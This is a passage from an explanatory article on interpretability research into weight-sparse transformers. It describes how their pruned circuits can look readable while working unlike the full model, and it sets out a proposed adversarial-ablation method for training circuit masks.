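If this account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list grows. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one opening bracket among 20. The full, unpruned model does make this mistake. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if a comment before the list contains unmatched opening brackets. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. When such predictions hold, they are stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because they concern the full model and inputs that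 played no part in the search.

The evidence covers only three tasks. Gao and colleagues chose them because their circuits looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. The interpretations apply mainly to these tasks. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The six corresponding channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without prompts from the task.

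Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so this method cannot explain the largest models directly. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed a "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

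A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models. This may help with the unused connections, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

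### Readable circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the approach on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. These circuits looked interpretable, but closer checks showed that some did not work like the model at all.

The simplest task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the mask kept only values that are strong on names and weak elsewhere. Anyone who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

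Drori then replaced the task with a meaningless one, in which the next word must be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The mask found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability above 0.95, although no model would have learned this rule from stories. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a larger circuit is only weak evidence that the model never learned the task.

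Single nodes could also play a different role in the circuit than in the full model. One simplified IOI task used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the circuit, one node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation at that position did not depend on the first name.

Some circuits found on the same task failed to generalise. Every training prompt had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. Drori trained 100 masks with different seeds, and 77 of them reached the target loss. Many of these used the second name, which always gives the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender. The full model gets 81% of those same-gender prompts right, so it must mostly use the first name.

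Such small circuits succeed partly because of layer normalisation. Suppose that in the full model ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole vector has length 100. After normalisation, the push towards the answer is 10/100, or 0.1. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes but shrinks the vector to length 10 has a push of 2/10, or 0.2. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes. They then generalised better to names of the same gender in one model but worse in another, so this change alone does not solve the problem.

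Not all of these failures apply to edge masks. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that using their means would have been more faithful. With means, even the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori's masks were also trained to give a required answer, whereas Edge Pruning trains its masks to match the model's output. Matching the output wouldn't train a mask to do the meaningless task, because the model doesn't do it. But a mask trained this way could still learn the wrong pronoun rule, since both rules agree with the model's usual answers on the training prompts. Hindsight bias in GraphMask's colour-counting task had a similar cause, because training doesn't penalise a mask for using a shortcut that gives the right answers.

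A commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter way to train masks. Ablating everything outside the circuit lets a search exploit lucky combinations, in which the effects of removing many important nodes happen to cancel. An adversary could instead choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate and which to leave intact. The mask would then minimise

the highest value of L(C ∪ S) over all sets S of nodes outside C,

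where C is the circuit, S contains the excluded nodes that stay intact, and L is the loss. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation fails as soon as the adversary restores one of the nodes involved. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. The commenter's group already trains a related method this way, which splits a model's weights into simpler components.

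Adversarial ablation would not solve every problem described here. In Conmy and colleagues' OR-gate model, a circuit with only one of the two heads would still pass, because its output is right whatever the adversary does with the other head. An adversary that changes only the ablations also cannot distinguish two pronoun rules if both pass on every training prompt. Distinguishing them requires prompts on which the rules disagree, such as sentences with two names of the same gender.
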